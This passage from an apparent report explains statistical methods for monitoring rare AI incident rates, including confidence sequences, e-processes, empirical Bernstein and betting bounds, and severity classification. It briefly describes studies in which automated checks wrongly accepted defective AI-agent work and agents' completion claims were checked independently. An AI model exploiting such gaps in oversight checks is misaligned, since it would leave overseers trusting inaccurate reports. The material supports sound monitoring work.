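An exact 95% interval for a small count usually misses the true rate less than 5% of the time, but recomputing it after every report can push the chance of at least one miss above 5%. Suppose that five reports each add a batch of runs with three expected incidents, and that a reader recomputes the interval each time from all the data so far. The first interval has a 1.2% chance of missing the true rate, but the chance that at least one of the five misses it is about 10%.

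Letting an incident trigger the report also biases the estimated rate upward. A developer that publishes on the day of its third incident, and divides three by the exposure up to that day, will on average overstate its rate by half, because the exposure leaves out the incident-free time that would have followed.

### From intervals to confidence sequences

The simplest fix is to divide the permitted error among the looks at the data. With five looks, if each interval has a 1% chance of missing the true rate, the chance that at least one misses is at most 5%. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) traces this method to Boole's inequality and notes the drawback that each look has to be stricter when there are more of them. Someone also has to decide how to divide the error before knowing how many reports there will be.

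A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one per update, with a stated probability that every interval contains the true value. It stays valid even if the number of updates isn't known in advance. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (Wang and Ramdas, 2023) distinguishes this from ordinary 95% intervals, where the probability of at least 95% applies to each interval separately rather than to all of them together.

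Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced confidence sequences under that name in 1967, for normally distributed data. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, extended them to many kinds of data whose exact distribution is unknown. They also proved that a series of intervals is a confidence sequence exactly when it keeps its coverage at any stopping time, meaning any moment chosen by looking at the data so far. One direction holds because if every interval is correct, so is the one at which the reader stops. For the other direction, the Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes *Confidence sequence* consider a reader who stops at the first interval that misses the true value. If this reader is wrong at most 5% of the time, the chance that any interval misses is at most 5%.

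Software engineers already use confidence sequences for rare failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a tool that runs a program on sampled inputs and stops once its error bound is small enough. The tool uses confidence sequences because ordinary intervals would lose their guarantee when the results determine when it stops.

### Why a fair process rarely grows large

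If a gambler starts with one dollar, never borrows, and bets only at fair odds, the chance that their wealth ever reaches 20 dollars is at most one in 20, however long they play. This bound follows from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20 dollars, or after a fixed number of rounds if that never happens. Every round is fair and the gambler's wealth stays constant after quitting, so the expected final wealth is still one dollar. Let q be the probability of reaching 20 dollars. Those outcomes contribute at least 20q to the expected wealth, and the others contribute zero or more because the gambler cannot go into debt. So 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 5%. This bound does not depend on the number of rounds, so it also holds when play has no limit.

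To apply this to incidents, an analyst sets up one such game for each candidate rate λ, using bets that would be fair if λ were the true rate. The game's running wealth is an e-process, a measure of evidence against λ whose expected value, if λ is true, is at most 1 whenever one stops. The analyst keeps every rate whose game's wealth has always stayed below 20. The true rate is one of the candidates, and its game is fair, so its wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The analyst therefore has at least a 95% chance of never excluding the true rate, however many reports arrive. This guarantee doesn't depend on the games for the wrong rates, but well-chosen bets make the wealth in those games grow quickly, which excludes the wrong rates sooner.

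### The Poisson case in full

Let N be the number of incidents so far and E the exposure, in units of 100,000 runs. A bet against a rate λ needs an alternative rate r. The wealth from betting on r is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under r divided by their probability under λ:

(r / λ)^N × e^(−(r − λ)E)

For example, in a bet on a rate of 3 incidents per 100,000 runs against a rate of 1, the wealth triples with every incident and is multiplied by e⁻², or about 0.14, over each 100,000 runs. After three incidents in 141,000 runs, the wealth is 27 × 0.06, or about 1.6, times its starting value.

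The bet is fair if λ is the true rate, meaning that expected wealth does not change. Over a further exposure h, the number K of new incidents is Poisson with mean λh, so the expected value of (r / λ)^K is e^((r − λ)h). Wealth is also multiplied by e^(−(r − λ)h) over the same exposure, which cancels that expected value.

Nobody knows which alternative to bet on, so the analyst spreads the initial dollar over all of them. Each share grows or shrinks in a fair game, so the total is fair as well. This is called the method of mixtures. Kaufmann and Koolen (2018), in *Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals*, trace its use for such processes to a 1970 paper by Robbins. For Poisson counts, the convenient way to spread the dollar is a gamma distribution with shape a and mean a / b, because the sum then has a closed form:

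M(λ) = b^a × Γ(a + N) × e^(λE) / [Γ(a) × (b + E)^(a + N) × λ^N]

Here Γ is the gamma function. The 95% confidence sequence consists of the rates at which M(λ) is below 20. Since M(λ) falls and then rises as λ increases, these rates form an interval, and a spreadsheet can find its two ends by trial and error.

Anthropic's July count gives N = 3 and E = 1.41. With a = b = 1, the formula reduces to 0.178 × e^(1.41λ) / λ³. At a rate of 2 per 100,000 runs this equals 0.37, so there is no evidence against that rate. It equals 236 at a rate of 10 and 205 at a rate of 0.1, so both rates are excluded because the values exceed 20. The interval runs from about 0.23 to 7.7, where the value equals 20. It is about 30% wider than the one-look exact interval of 0.44 to 6.2, but the reader can update it after every later report and it stays valid.

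The September report was such an update. If the overlooked batch was small compared with the original 141,006 runs, the interval for four incidents is about 0.40 to 9.3. Adding the incident without the batch's other runs would amount to betting after seeing the result.

With no incidents at all, the upper limit has a simple form:

[ln 20 + a × ln(1 + E / b)] / E

The first term is the rule of three, and the second is the amount added to allow checking the data any number of times. With a = b = 1, showing that a rate is below 1 per 100,000 takes 474,000 runs without an incident. A test that checks the data only once needs 300,000 runs if no incident has occurred and 474,000 if one has.

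The bets are fair only if the events are independent, so here too the right unit is the incident or its cause rather than the run.

### Five reports in a row

The counts in the next table are invented. A regulator tolerates a rate of 1 per 100,000 runs and plans to intervene if the whole interval lies above that rate. All intervals are per 100,000 runs, and the confidence sequence uses a = b = 1.

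| Report | Runs so far | Incidents so far | One-look exact interval | Confidence sequence | Sequence allowing drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.01 to 6.2 | 0 to 7.2 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 6 | 1.1 to 6.5 | 0.62 to 8.5 | 0.45 to 8.2 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 7 | 0.70 to 3.6 | 0.45 to 4.4 | 0.34 to 4.5 |
| 4 | 700,000 | 9 | 0.59 to 2.4 | 0.40 to 3.0 | 0.34 to 3.0 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 11 | 0.55 to 2.0 | 0.39 to 2.4 | 0.35 to 2.4 |

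The second report adds five incidents, which puts the whole one-look interval above the tolerated rate, so a regulator using that interval would intervene. By the fifth report the estimate has fallen to 1.1, and every later one-look interval contains the tolerated rate. The confidence sequence includes that rate after every report.

Readers can also combine the intervals in a confidence sequence. If the true rate is constant, all the intervals contain it with at least the stated probability, and so does their overlap. After five reports, that overlap runs from 0.62 to 2.4. The overlap of the one-look intervals is narrower, from 1.1 to 2.0, but it has no such guarantee and would miss a true rate of 1.

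Waiting has its own cost. If the developer's rate really had jumped to 3, the regulator with the confidence sequence would have learned of it later. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, give a formula for how fast evidence accumulates against a wrong rate. When the true rate is λ and the candidate is λ₀, the logarithm of the e-process grows in the long run by

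λ × ln(λ / λ₀) − (λ − λ₀)

per unit of exposure. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3. If the true rate is 2 per 100,000 runs, ruling out a rate of 4 takes roughly 490,000 runs and ruling out a rate of 1 takes roughly 780,000, before adding the cost of spreading the bets.

### When the rate drifts

The gamma mixture over rates assumes one constant rate for the whole record. This assumption is hard to defend for a developer that replaces its models every few months and fixes faults as it finds them. If the rate changes, no single λ is correct for the whole record, and the guarantee no longer holds.

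Lindon and Kallus, who developed their method at Netflix, avoid this assumption by changing what the bets are about. Instead of betting on a particular alternative rate, the analyst bets that the true rate is some fixed multiple of the candidate at every moment, and spreads the dollar over the multiples. The candidate can then be any path of rates over time. The path affects the result only through L, the total number of incidents it predicts up to now:

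M(L) = φ^φ × Γ(φ + N) × e^L / [Γ(φ) × (φ + L)^(φ + N)]

The number φ sets how tightly the bets cluster around a multiplier of one. The analyst keeps the values of L for which M(L) is at most 20 and divides them by the exposure. The resulting range covers the average rate so far, even if the rate changed along the way. The fairness argument still holds if the developer repairs a fault after an incident, as long as the rate over the next period depends only on what has already happened.

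For the July count with φ = 1, the interval runs from about 0 to 8.0 per 100,000 runs. Three incidents can never produce a positive lower limit at this φ, because M(L) is only 6 when L is zero. A fourth incident at the same exposure would raise the limit to 0.03. In the invented series, the two versions nearly agree by the third report, so allowing for drift changes the interval little once a handful of incidents has accumulated. Because developers change their models, the version that allows for drift seems the better default for a record that spans several models.

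Lindon and Kallus describe a test in which Netflix sent new playback code to some Android devices. A bug made playback crash, calls to customer support rose, and their method detected the difference almost at once. Netflix uses the method to monitor all its active experiments. The same mathematics applies to AI intrusions, although they are far rarer than support calls. However, a recent rise can be hard to see in the average rate, and detecting a change requires a different kind of alarm.

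In both versions, an analyst cannot take the overlap of the intervals if the rate drifts, because each interval then covers a different average.

### Choosing a and b

The gamma distribution is a betting plan, so a poor choice makes the interval wider but still valid. The table shows the effect for Anthropic's 141,006 runs, with the actual three incidents and with a hypothetical 28. Rates are per 100,000 runs.

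| Method | Average rate in the plan | Interval, 3 incidents | Interval, 28 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 0.23 to 7.7 | 5.3 to 50 |
| a = 10, b = 5 | 2 | 0.32 to 6.8 | 3.3 to 61 |
| a = 1, b = 0.01 | 100 | 0.09 to 10 | 9.8 to 35 |
| One-look exact | none | 0.44 to 6.2 | 13 to 29 |

The plan with a = 10 and b = 5 puts nearly all its weight on rates close to 2, so it does well only when the data agree. The plan centred on 100 is somewhat less precise at low rates but copes much better when the rate is unexpectedly high. For a regulator worried about that possibility, a spread-out plan is worth the wider intervals.

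Howard and colleagues explain that making a confidence sequence narrower at some sample sizes makes it wider at others, and they advise tuning it to the sizes that matter. For normally distributed data, one of their standard sequences extends about 3.0 standard errors on either side of the estimate at the size it was tuned for and 3.6 at a hundred times that size, compared with 1.96 for the one-look interval. They also give a sequence that stays at most twice as wide as the one-look interval while the sample grows by a factor of 100,000.

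The analyst must fix a and b before seeing the data. Someone who picks them afterwards can choose values that exclude an unwelcome rate. The July figures were public before anyone proposed a = b = 1, so the interval of 0.23 to 7.7 illustrates the method, but the method's guarantee does not strictly apply to it. A reader starting now could use the July count to choose a and b (a = 4 and b = 2.41, say) and begin the sequence with the next batch of runs. A regulator could do better by prescribing the same a and b for all developers before the first filings arrive.

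### Planned looks

Clinical trialists mostly settled on a different method, the group-sequential design. They decide in advance how many times to analyse the data, and use a stricter significance level each time than they would for a single analysis. Pocock's version uses the same level every time, as in the last column of the first table. For a trial with up to ten analyses, Pocock suggested stopping only for a result significant at the 1% level.

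One of Pocock's examples is a trial that compared two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma at five points. At the fifth analysis the difference was significant at the 5% level but not at the required 1.6%, so Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive.

*Sequential methods and trial protocols* notes two drawbacks of a flat threshold. Early stopping is fairly easy, and many clinicians find it hard to accept a final result as non-significant when it would have passed an ordinary test. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed demanding very strong evidence at the early looks and relaxing the threshold later. That is sensible for drug trials, but a flat threshold may suit incident monitoring better, since early warning is much of its purpose. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* compares both kinds of threshold for adverse events that can recur, in trials with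 plasma donors.

Later methods allowed a more flexible schedule. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced alpha spending, in which the organisers decide how fast to use up the permitted 5% as information accumulates, without fixing the exact times of the looks. Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull developed repeated confidence intervals, the interval counterpart of these tests. According to the abstract in *Discussion on a paper by Jennison and Turnbull* (1989), the method can handle groups of unpredictable size. Gluud and Thorlund report in the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* that American and European drug regulators endorsed these designs in guidance first published in 1998.

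The best argument for planned looks is that the interval doesn't have to be widened to allow for looks that nobody will take. With five planned reports and Pocock's levels, the exact interval for the July count would be about 0.28 to 7.4, slightly narrower than the confidence sequence. But with ten planned reports, the interval would be 0.24 to 7.7, almost identical to the sequence, and its guarantee would end at the tenth report.

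A written plan also brings discipline. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, wants the method for handling repeated looks settled in the protocol, and the same document would have to define what counts as an incident. (The guideline puts the error from five unadjusted looks at about 19%, which is the figure for ten looks in Pocock's table. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* agrees with Pocock on 14%.)

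A group-sequential design, with its planned looks at the data, could fit California's annual reports well, but the dates of the underlying filings depend on when incidents occur. Alpha spending allows irregular dates, but its guarantee assumes that the results did not influence the dates. A confidence sequence is therefore safer for reports triggered by incidents.

### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analyst would question whether repeated updates need a correction. Updating a gamma prior, as in the pooled estimates for several developers, uses only the number of incidents and the exposure, so the result doesn't depend on how often anyone looked or why they stopped. With a = b = 1, the July count gives a mean of 1.7 and a 95% interval of 0.45 to 3.6 per 100,000 runs, less than half as wide as the confidence sequence.

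The argument for this view is based on the likelihood principle, which holds that data should affect a conclusion only through how probable each candidate rate makes them. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of a book by Armitage, argued on these grounds that a testing plan's error rates are unsuitable for interpreting data. Suppose two regulators read the same report of three incidents in 141,006 runs. One had planned to analyze the data once, and the other had planned to do so ten times. Frequentist methods give them different intervals, even though the model's behavior was the same and only the regulators' plans differed.

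Gelman (2018), a statistician who favours Bayesian methods, discussed a study whose researchers had kept adding animals until the result was significant. He objected to using statistical significance as a decision rule at all and thought people disputing false discovery rates were arguing about the wrong issue.

If the true rate was drawn from the prior, a 95% Bayesian interval contains it 95% of the time, whatever rule decided when to stop. Frequentists reply that this guarantee is an average over the prior, while a developer has one particular rate. If that rate were 10 per 100,000 runs, which is very unlikely under the prior above, the Bayesian interval from a batch of Anthropic's size would contain it only 44% of the time, even with a single look. A vaguer prior mostly fixes this problem, but it produces nearly the same interval as the one-look formula, and with repeated looks that interval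 will eventually miss the true rate.

The two approaches use the same prior and updated densities. The e-process M(λ) is the prior density at λ divided by the updated density, so the confidence sequence keeps every rate whose updated density is more than a twentieth of its prior density. The Bayesian interval keeps the rates that are now most plausible. The confidence sequence is wider because it drops a rate only when the data have greatly reduced its density, however implausible the rate was to begin with.

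A company that runs tests for a year and then picks the cut-off date that makes its record look best is using later results to choose that date. A Bayesian interval does not account for this unless the analyst models the choice. A confidence sequence remains valid because, as Howard and colleagues prove, its coverage holds even at times chosen with hindsight. This guarantee requires a starting date fixed in advance and a complete record up to the cut-off, and readers of voluntary disclosures can rarely check either. Where both conditions hold, the confidence sequence's extra width is worth accepting because readers do not have to trust the developer's timing. A company deciding internally whether to pause a model has no reason to pick a flattering date, so a Bayesian interval is usually the better choice if the company has good evidence for its prior.

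## Bounds that use the observed variance

The intervals so far record only whether an incident occurred in each run. A regulator may prefer to score each run's harm from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst outcome on the scale) and ask for the average score. The exact count limits don't apply to this average, because they rely on the binomial or Poisson formula, and no such formula describes harm scores. Other bounds hold for any distribution of scores, as long as every score lies within a known range.

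### From Hoeffding to empirical Bernstein

Wassily Hoeffding published the simplest of these bounds in 1963. For n independent scores with an average of x̄, the true mean is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

x̄ + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

For a 95% limit, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. The margin then depends only on the number of scores, so it has to be wide enough for the most variable scores possible, an even mix of zeros and ones, with a variance of 1/4.

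Scores for rare incidents vary far less than the maximum variance of 1/4 that Hoeffding's inequality allows for. A score that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. Graded scores with the same mean vary even less, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. If the three July incidents count as scores of 1 among 141,006, the observed variance is about 0.00002, nearly 12,000 times smaller than 1/4. Hoeffding's upper limit for these data is 328 per 100,000 runs, about 150 times the observed rate.

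Sergei Bernstein's bound replaces the worst case with the true variance V. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give it in this form, which follows from a closely related inequality by George Bennett:

x̄ + √[2V ln(1/δ) / n] + ln(1/δ) / (3n)

With V = 1/4, the square-root term equals Hoeffding's margin, and a smaller V shrinks it. The last term allows for rare high scores, which the variance alone describes poorly. If someone knew that V equalled the observed variance, the July limit would be 5.8 per 100,000. But V is unknown, and for 0/1 scores knowing it would amount to knowing the rate.

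Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance v instead:

x̄ + √[2v ln(2/δ) / n] + 7 ln(2/δ) / [3(n − 1)]

The observed variance may be too low by chance, so the proof first bounds that error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true standard deviation exceeds the observed one by no more than √[2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 1)]. Substituting this into Bernstein's formula raises the coefficient of ln(1/δ) / (n − 1) from 1/3 to 7/3. The logarithm then becomes ln(2/δ) because the bounds on the mean and the variance must both hold, and each gets half of the allowed error probability δ.

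For the July data, the three parts are 2.1, 3.3 and 6.1 per 100,000, which add up to an upper limit of about 12. Using the observed variance lowers Hoeffding's limit by a factor of nearly 30. The one-sided exact Poisson limit is lower still, at 5.5, because it uses the fact that the scores can only be 0 or 1, so the exact method remains the better choice for plain counts.

### An example with graded scores

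Suppose a developer reviews 100,000 runs and scores the harm in each. The numbers are invented.

| Harm score | Runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99,900 |
| 0.05 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 |

The scores add up to 14.5, so the average is 14.5 points per 100,000 runs, where one point is the harm of a single worst-case run. Hoeffding's upper limit is 402 points and the empirical Bernstein limit is 29.

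An analyst could still use the exact method by counting all 100 harmful runs as if each had scored 1. This gives a valid limit of 118, about four times the empirical Bernstein limit. Computing a separate exact limit for each of the four harmful levels, with the 5% error divided among them, gives about 29, the same as empirical Bernstein. This works only because the scale has few levels. If reviewers could give scores such as 0.37, most levels would contain one run or none, and the separate limits would add up to a much larger total.

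Maurer and Pontil prove their bound for independent scores, even if their means differ. The bound then covers the average of those means, so a record can mix several models. But runs that share a fault don't give independent scores. Scoring whole weeks instead of runs would put most clusters of such runs within a single score, but it would leave only 52 scores a year, too few for a tight bound. With 52 scores, the last term of the bound alone is 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

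### Updating after every run

The bounds above hold for a single analysis at a sample size fixed in advance. Howard and colleagues give an empirical Bernstein confidence sequence that holds after every update. Before each run, the analyst predicts its score, usually with the average of the scores so far. After the run, the analyst adds the squared prediction error to a running total, W. After t runs, one version of the 95% interval is x̄ plus or minus

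{1.7 × √[W × (ln ln(2W) + 3.8)] + 3.4 × ln ln(2W) + 13} / t

where W counts as 1 if it is smaller than that. Any rule for the predictions keeps the interval valid, as long as it uses only earlier information, and better predictions make it narrower. For the July data, W is about 3 and the interval runs from 0 to 17 per 100,000. For the graded scores it runs from 0 to 38. The constant 13 accounts for over half of both margins. Howard and colleagues note that a version without a closed formula may be tighter.

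They also simulated scores that equalled 1 with 1% probability. A sequence based on Hoeffding's inequality was far too wide. Plugging the observed variance into a formula for normally distributed data gave intervals so narrow that they missed the true mean too often. The empirical Bernstein sequence stayed within its stated error rate and was nearly as narrow as a method designed for this kind of data.

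### Betting on the next score

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) applies the fair-game argument behind e-processes directly to the scores. The Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals, and one form of the empirical Bernstein interval, are special cases of this method (*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, 2023).

As with counts, the analyst plays one game for each candidate, here a mean m, and excludes the candidate if one dollar grows to 20. For an upper limit, the analyst bets that the true mean is below m, choosing a stake s before each run. A run that scores x then multiplies the bettor's wealth by

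1 + s(m − x)

If m is the true mean, this multiplier averages 1, so the game is fair. A harmless run brings a tiny gain, and a harmful run brings a loss proportional to its score.

With the graded scores and a constant stake of one half, the harmful runs together divide the bettor's wealth by about 2,900. Against a candidate of 30 points per 100,000, the small gains multiply it by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, so the bettor ends with more than 1,000 dollars and the analyst excludes the candidate. Against a candidate of 20, the gains multiply it by only e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the bettor ends with 8 dollars and the analyst keeps the candidate. The analyst can exclude candidates above 21.9 points per 100,000.

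| Method | Limit for 3 incidents in 141,006 runs | Limit for the graded scores | Valid after every update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 328 | 402 | no |
| Empirical Bernstein | 12 | 29 | no |
| Betting, stake of one half | 7.2 | 22 | yes |
| Exact Poisson | 5.5 | not available | no |

All limits are one-sided 95% limits per 100,000 runs. Betting has a stronger guarantee than the empirical Bernstein bound and still gives lower limits here, because it uses the scores directly and avoids the loose approximations that produce a neat formula. With 0/1 scores, a stake of one half is practically the same as the earlier Poisson bet with an alternative of half the candidate rate.

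The limit depends on the stake. In the graded example, a stake of 0.1 would give a limit of 45, and the best constant stake, about 0.7, would give 21. But the bettor must choose each stake from past scores only, because a bettor who saw the next score first could stake nothing on harmful runs and win against every candidate, including the true one.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend setting the stake for run t at

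s = √{2 ln(2/δ) / [v × t × ln(t + 1)]}

where v is an estimate of the variance from the earlier runs. The estimate starts at 1/4, the largest possible value, and falls as harmless runs accumulate, so the stakes are larger when the scores vary little. They also cap the stake at roughly 1/2 or 3/4. After 100,000 runs without harm the formula gives a stake of 1.25, so the cap decides. After three incidents in 141,006 runs it gives about 0.43.

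The cap on the stake protects the bettor from ruin. If no harm occurs, a stake close to 1 gives the rule of three, which is the lowest limit, in the table's terms, that a clean record allows. But with that stake, the first run that scores 1 would wipe out nearly all the money, and the bettor would then need a very long clean record to exclude any value of the mean. For a two-sided interval, the bettor splits the initial dollar between bets that the mean is below m and bets that it is above m.

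Betting has practical drawbacks. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the tightest betting sequences usually have no closed formula and take longer to update as the record grows. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) argues that the usual stakes may be a poor choice when the number of observations has a firm upper limit, because their designers assumed an endless stream of data. A developer that knows it will run only 50,000 tests should choose its stakes for that number.

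### Rare failures in ordinary software

DiSE, the program-testing tool by Ray and Thakkar, uses a closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequence from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas to estimate how often a program fails when its inputs follow a known distribution. It divides the possible inputs into regions according to the branches in the program's code. A region needs no sampling if an automated solver can prove that the program always behaves the same way there. DiSE samples the other regions, with a separate confidence sequence for each, and at every step works on the region with the largest expected reduction in error per unit of computing effort.

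In one of Ray and Thakkar's examples, a fault can occur only for inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of use. About one random input in 176 falls in that range, so sampling only inside it makes each run 176 times as informative. In an experiment with a condition that held for about 0.7% of inputs, DiSE took about 520 runs to determine whether the rate was above or below a threshold. Plain sampling gave no answer within 200,000 runs when the threshold was within 0.05 percentage points of the true rate.

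The results on 126 programs from a software-verification competition were more mixed. On 121 of them, DiSE matched or beat a method that relied only on proofs. It did better than plain sampling on 64 and worse on 62, and its median margin of error was 0.0030, compared with 0.0005 for plain sampling. Many of these programs had rates close to zero, where the Wilson intervals used for plain sampling are narrow. In a separate test, plain sampling was also more efficient once the event's probability exceeded about 1%. So most of DiSE's advantage came from ruling out regions where the event could not occur, and only part of it from the variance-adaptive sequence.

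Although no solver can prove that a large language model behaves well over a whole region of inputs, a developer can set aside runs in which an incident was impossible, such as those in an environment without a network connection, and concentrate its review on the rest. Ray and Thakkar calculate that proofs covering all but a thousandth of the inputs reduce the number of clean runs needed to certify a very low failure rate by a factor of a thousand. For AI, the reduction would depend on being certain that the excluded runs were harmless and knowing how often each kind of run occurs in real use, whereas DiSE takes the distribution of inputs as given.

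### An average that describes the past

The betting method, like the count-based sequence for a constant rate, does not allow for drift. It assumes that the expected score, given everything that has happened so far, is the same for every run. *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs* (2026) confirms that the runs may depend on one another as long as this assumption holds.

The sequence by Howard and colleagues does not require a constant mean or independent runs. At each update, it covers the average expected score of all runs so far. If one incident reveals a fault that makes the next more likely, the expected score of the next run rises, and the average includes that rise.

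This flexibility makes the intervals wider. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (2026), which estimates what share of a stream of texts carries an AI watermark, compares the two kinds of sequence in simulations. When the share stayed constant, the sequence for the running average was about twice as wide as the betting sequence. In another simulation, the share rose from 0 to 40% and then fell to 10%. After 20,000 texts, the interval for the running average was 21.2% to 31.6%, which contained the actual running average of 22.4% but not the current share of 10%.

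A regulator who read such an interval as a forecast would therefore expect more than twice as many cases as the latest rate implied. If the rate had risen instead, the regulator would expect too few cases.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, address this problem by naming the quantity they estimate. Their software runs AI agents on set tasks and logs every attempt. An independent automatic check decides whether each task is done, regardless of whether the agent claims to have finished. They report a confidence sequence for the average chance, over the logged attempts, that the check accepts defective work. They name this as the quantity covered in both the command-line display and the machine-readable output.

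They then simulated how often nominal 95% intervals contained this average, and how often they contained the long-run rate across all task steps.

| Quantity the interval should contain | Confidence sequence | Fixed-sample interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the logged attempts | 100% | 95.9% |
| Long-run rate, log from 1 step | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Long-run rate, log from 6 steps | 97.2% | 84.5% |
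| Long-run rate, log from 30 steps | 99.8% | 97.8% |

A log from a single step shows how one check behaves but provides little information about others. Anthropic's July incidents have the same weakness because they share a cause. To check whether coverage was 100% only because the intervals were very wide, Bhardwaj and colleagues shrank them to 60% of their original width, and coverage fell to about 26%.

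On their own test data, the upper limit on wrong acceptances was 6.6% for a single look and 19.2% for the sequence. The sequence allows repeated looks, but its limit is almost three times as high. Wrong acceptances are counts, so a sequence designed for counts would probably have been narrower.

Another result from Bhardwaj and colleagues shows that an upper limit estimated from past data can be far too low under new conditions. After they repaired the checks, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately spoiled pieces of work, which gave an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of wrong acceptance. They then left the checks unchanged and spoiled the work in new ways, and the checks wrongly accepted 23.3% of it. The 1.8% limit was valid for the kinds of defect in the first test, which they had in mind when they made the repairs, but not for the new ones.

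### Where these bounds break down

Every method here needs a highest possible score, because without one a single future incident could outweigh all the recorded incidents combined. Financial losses and numbers of people affected have no natural maximum.

A very high maximum keeps the bound valid but makes it useless. Suppose 10 incidents in 100,000 runs cost $1,000 each, an average of 10 cents per run, and the analyst sets the maximum at $10 million. The last term of the empirical Bernstein bound grows in proportion to the maximum, so the upper limit is about $861 per run. A better formula could not help much, because 100,000 runs without a $10 million incident are still compatible with a rate of 3 such incidents per 100,000 runs, which alone would cost an average of $300 per run. Reducing the maximum to $100,000 lowers the limit to about $9, but the limit then covers only the first $100,000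 of each loss.

The observed variance also gives no information before the first incident, when it is zero. An analyst who puts zero into Bernstein's formula as the true variance gets a limit of 1 / n, a third of the 3 / n given by the rule of three. The empirical Bernstein bound avoids this error because its last term does not depend on the variance, but its limit of 8.6 / n is almost three times as high as the rule of three's. Betting with a stake of one half gives a limit of 6 / n.

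Stakes are hard to tune at this stage for the same reason. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026), which scores predictions of rare extremes, finds that when such events are scarce, spreading bets over many stakes puts most of the weight far from the best stake. It addresses this by setting the stakes on an initial stretch of data and starting the confidence sequence afterwards. A developer with only three incidents on record would have to use one or two of them to set the stakes, leaving them out of the confidence sequence.

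## Severity when a few incidents do most of the harm

When harm has no fixed maximum, the average over a handful of incidents depends mainly on whether the sample happens to include a very large one. In Anthropic's July record, for example, one incident accounted for 15 of the 17 or more outside systems affected.

### How reports record severity

Money is the most convenient measure because an analyst can add up losses from different incidents, but developers seldom report it. Anthropic, for example, reported affected systems and database rows rather than costs. Insurers cannot yet supply the missing figures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing cyber and liability policies, and that nobody prices it separately.

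Legal thresholds for severity are often based on the number of people harmed or affected as well as on monetary damage. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these thresholds. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property damage above $1 billion. The European Union's rules for computer failures at financial firms include a threshold of 100,000 affected clients.

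Public catalogues mostly rate severity in ordinal classes, which rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one is than another. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), using categories based on work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The classes are wide. In MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, class 3 property damage runs from $1 million to $100 million and class 4 from $100 million to $10 billion.

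A language model assigns the tracker's ratings. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that the model's rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) measures agreement between raters with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, kappa averaged 0.69 between a language model and people, and 0.56 among the people. These averages come from only a few pairs of raters, so they don't show that the model is better.

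### Why an average class means little

Suppose one developer has two class 3 incidents of property damage, and another has one in class 2 and one in class 4. Both have an average class of 3. The first developer's incidents cost between $2 million and $200 million in total, while the second's cost at least $100 million and possibly $10 billion. Relabelling the classes 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100 would keep the incidents in the same order, but the second developer would now rank as worse, with an average of 6 compared with 3.

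Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyse 1,498 incidents from the tracker and note that the labels do not justify treating the steps between classes as equal. For a preliminary ranking they use AIH, a measure from *AI Harmonics* (2025). AIH is the area under the curve of the cumulative share of incidents plotted against class rank.

That does not quite escape the difficulty. With m classes and straight lines between the points, the area equals

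(average rank − ½) / m

which is the average of equally spaced classes in another form. If every incident had a rating of 1, the second of the six levels from 0 to 5, the formula would give 0.25. Environmental harms, which cluster at the bottom of the scale, score 0.2499. Giudici and colleagues' main results use measures of concentration instead, and they caution that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity.

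Adding severity classes across different kinds of harm is even harder. Mylius does not treat a 3 for privacy as equivalent to a 3 for physical injury. Gomez and colleagues tested two cases, one involving sexual deepfakes and the other psychological harm, that each reached level 3 in several categories. Their framework could not combine those ratings into a higher one.

### A separate rate for each class

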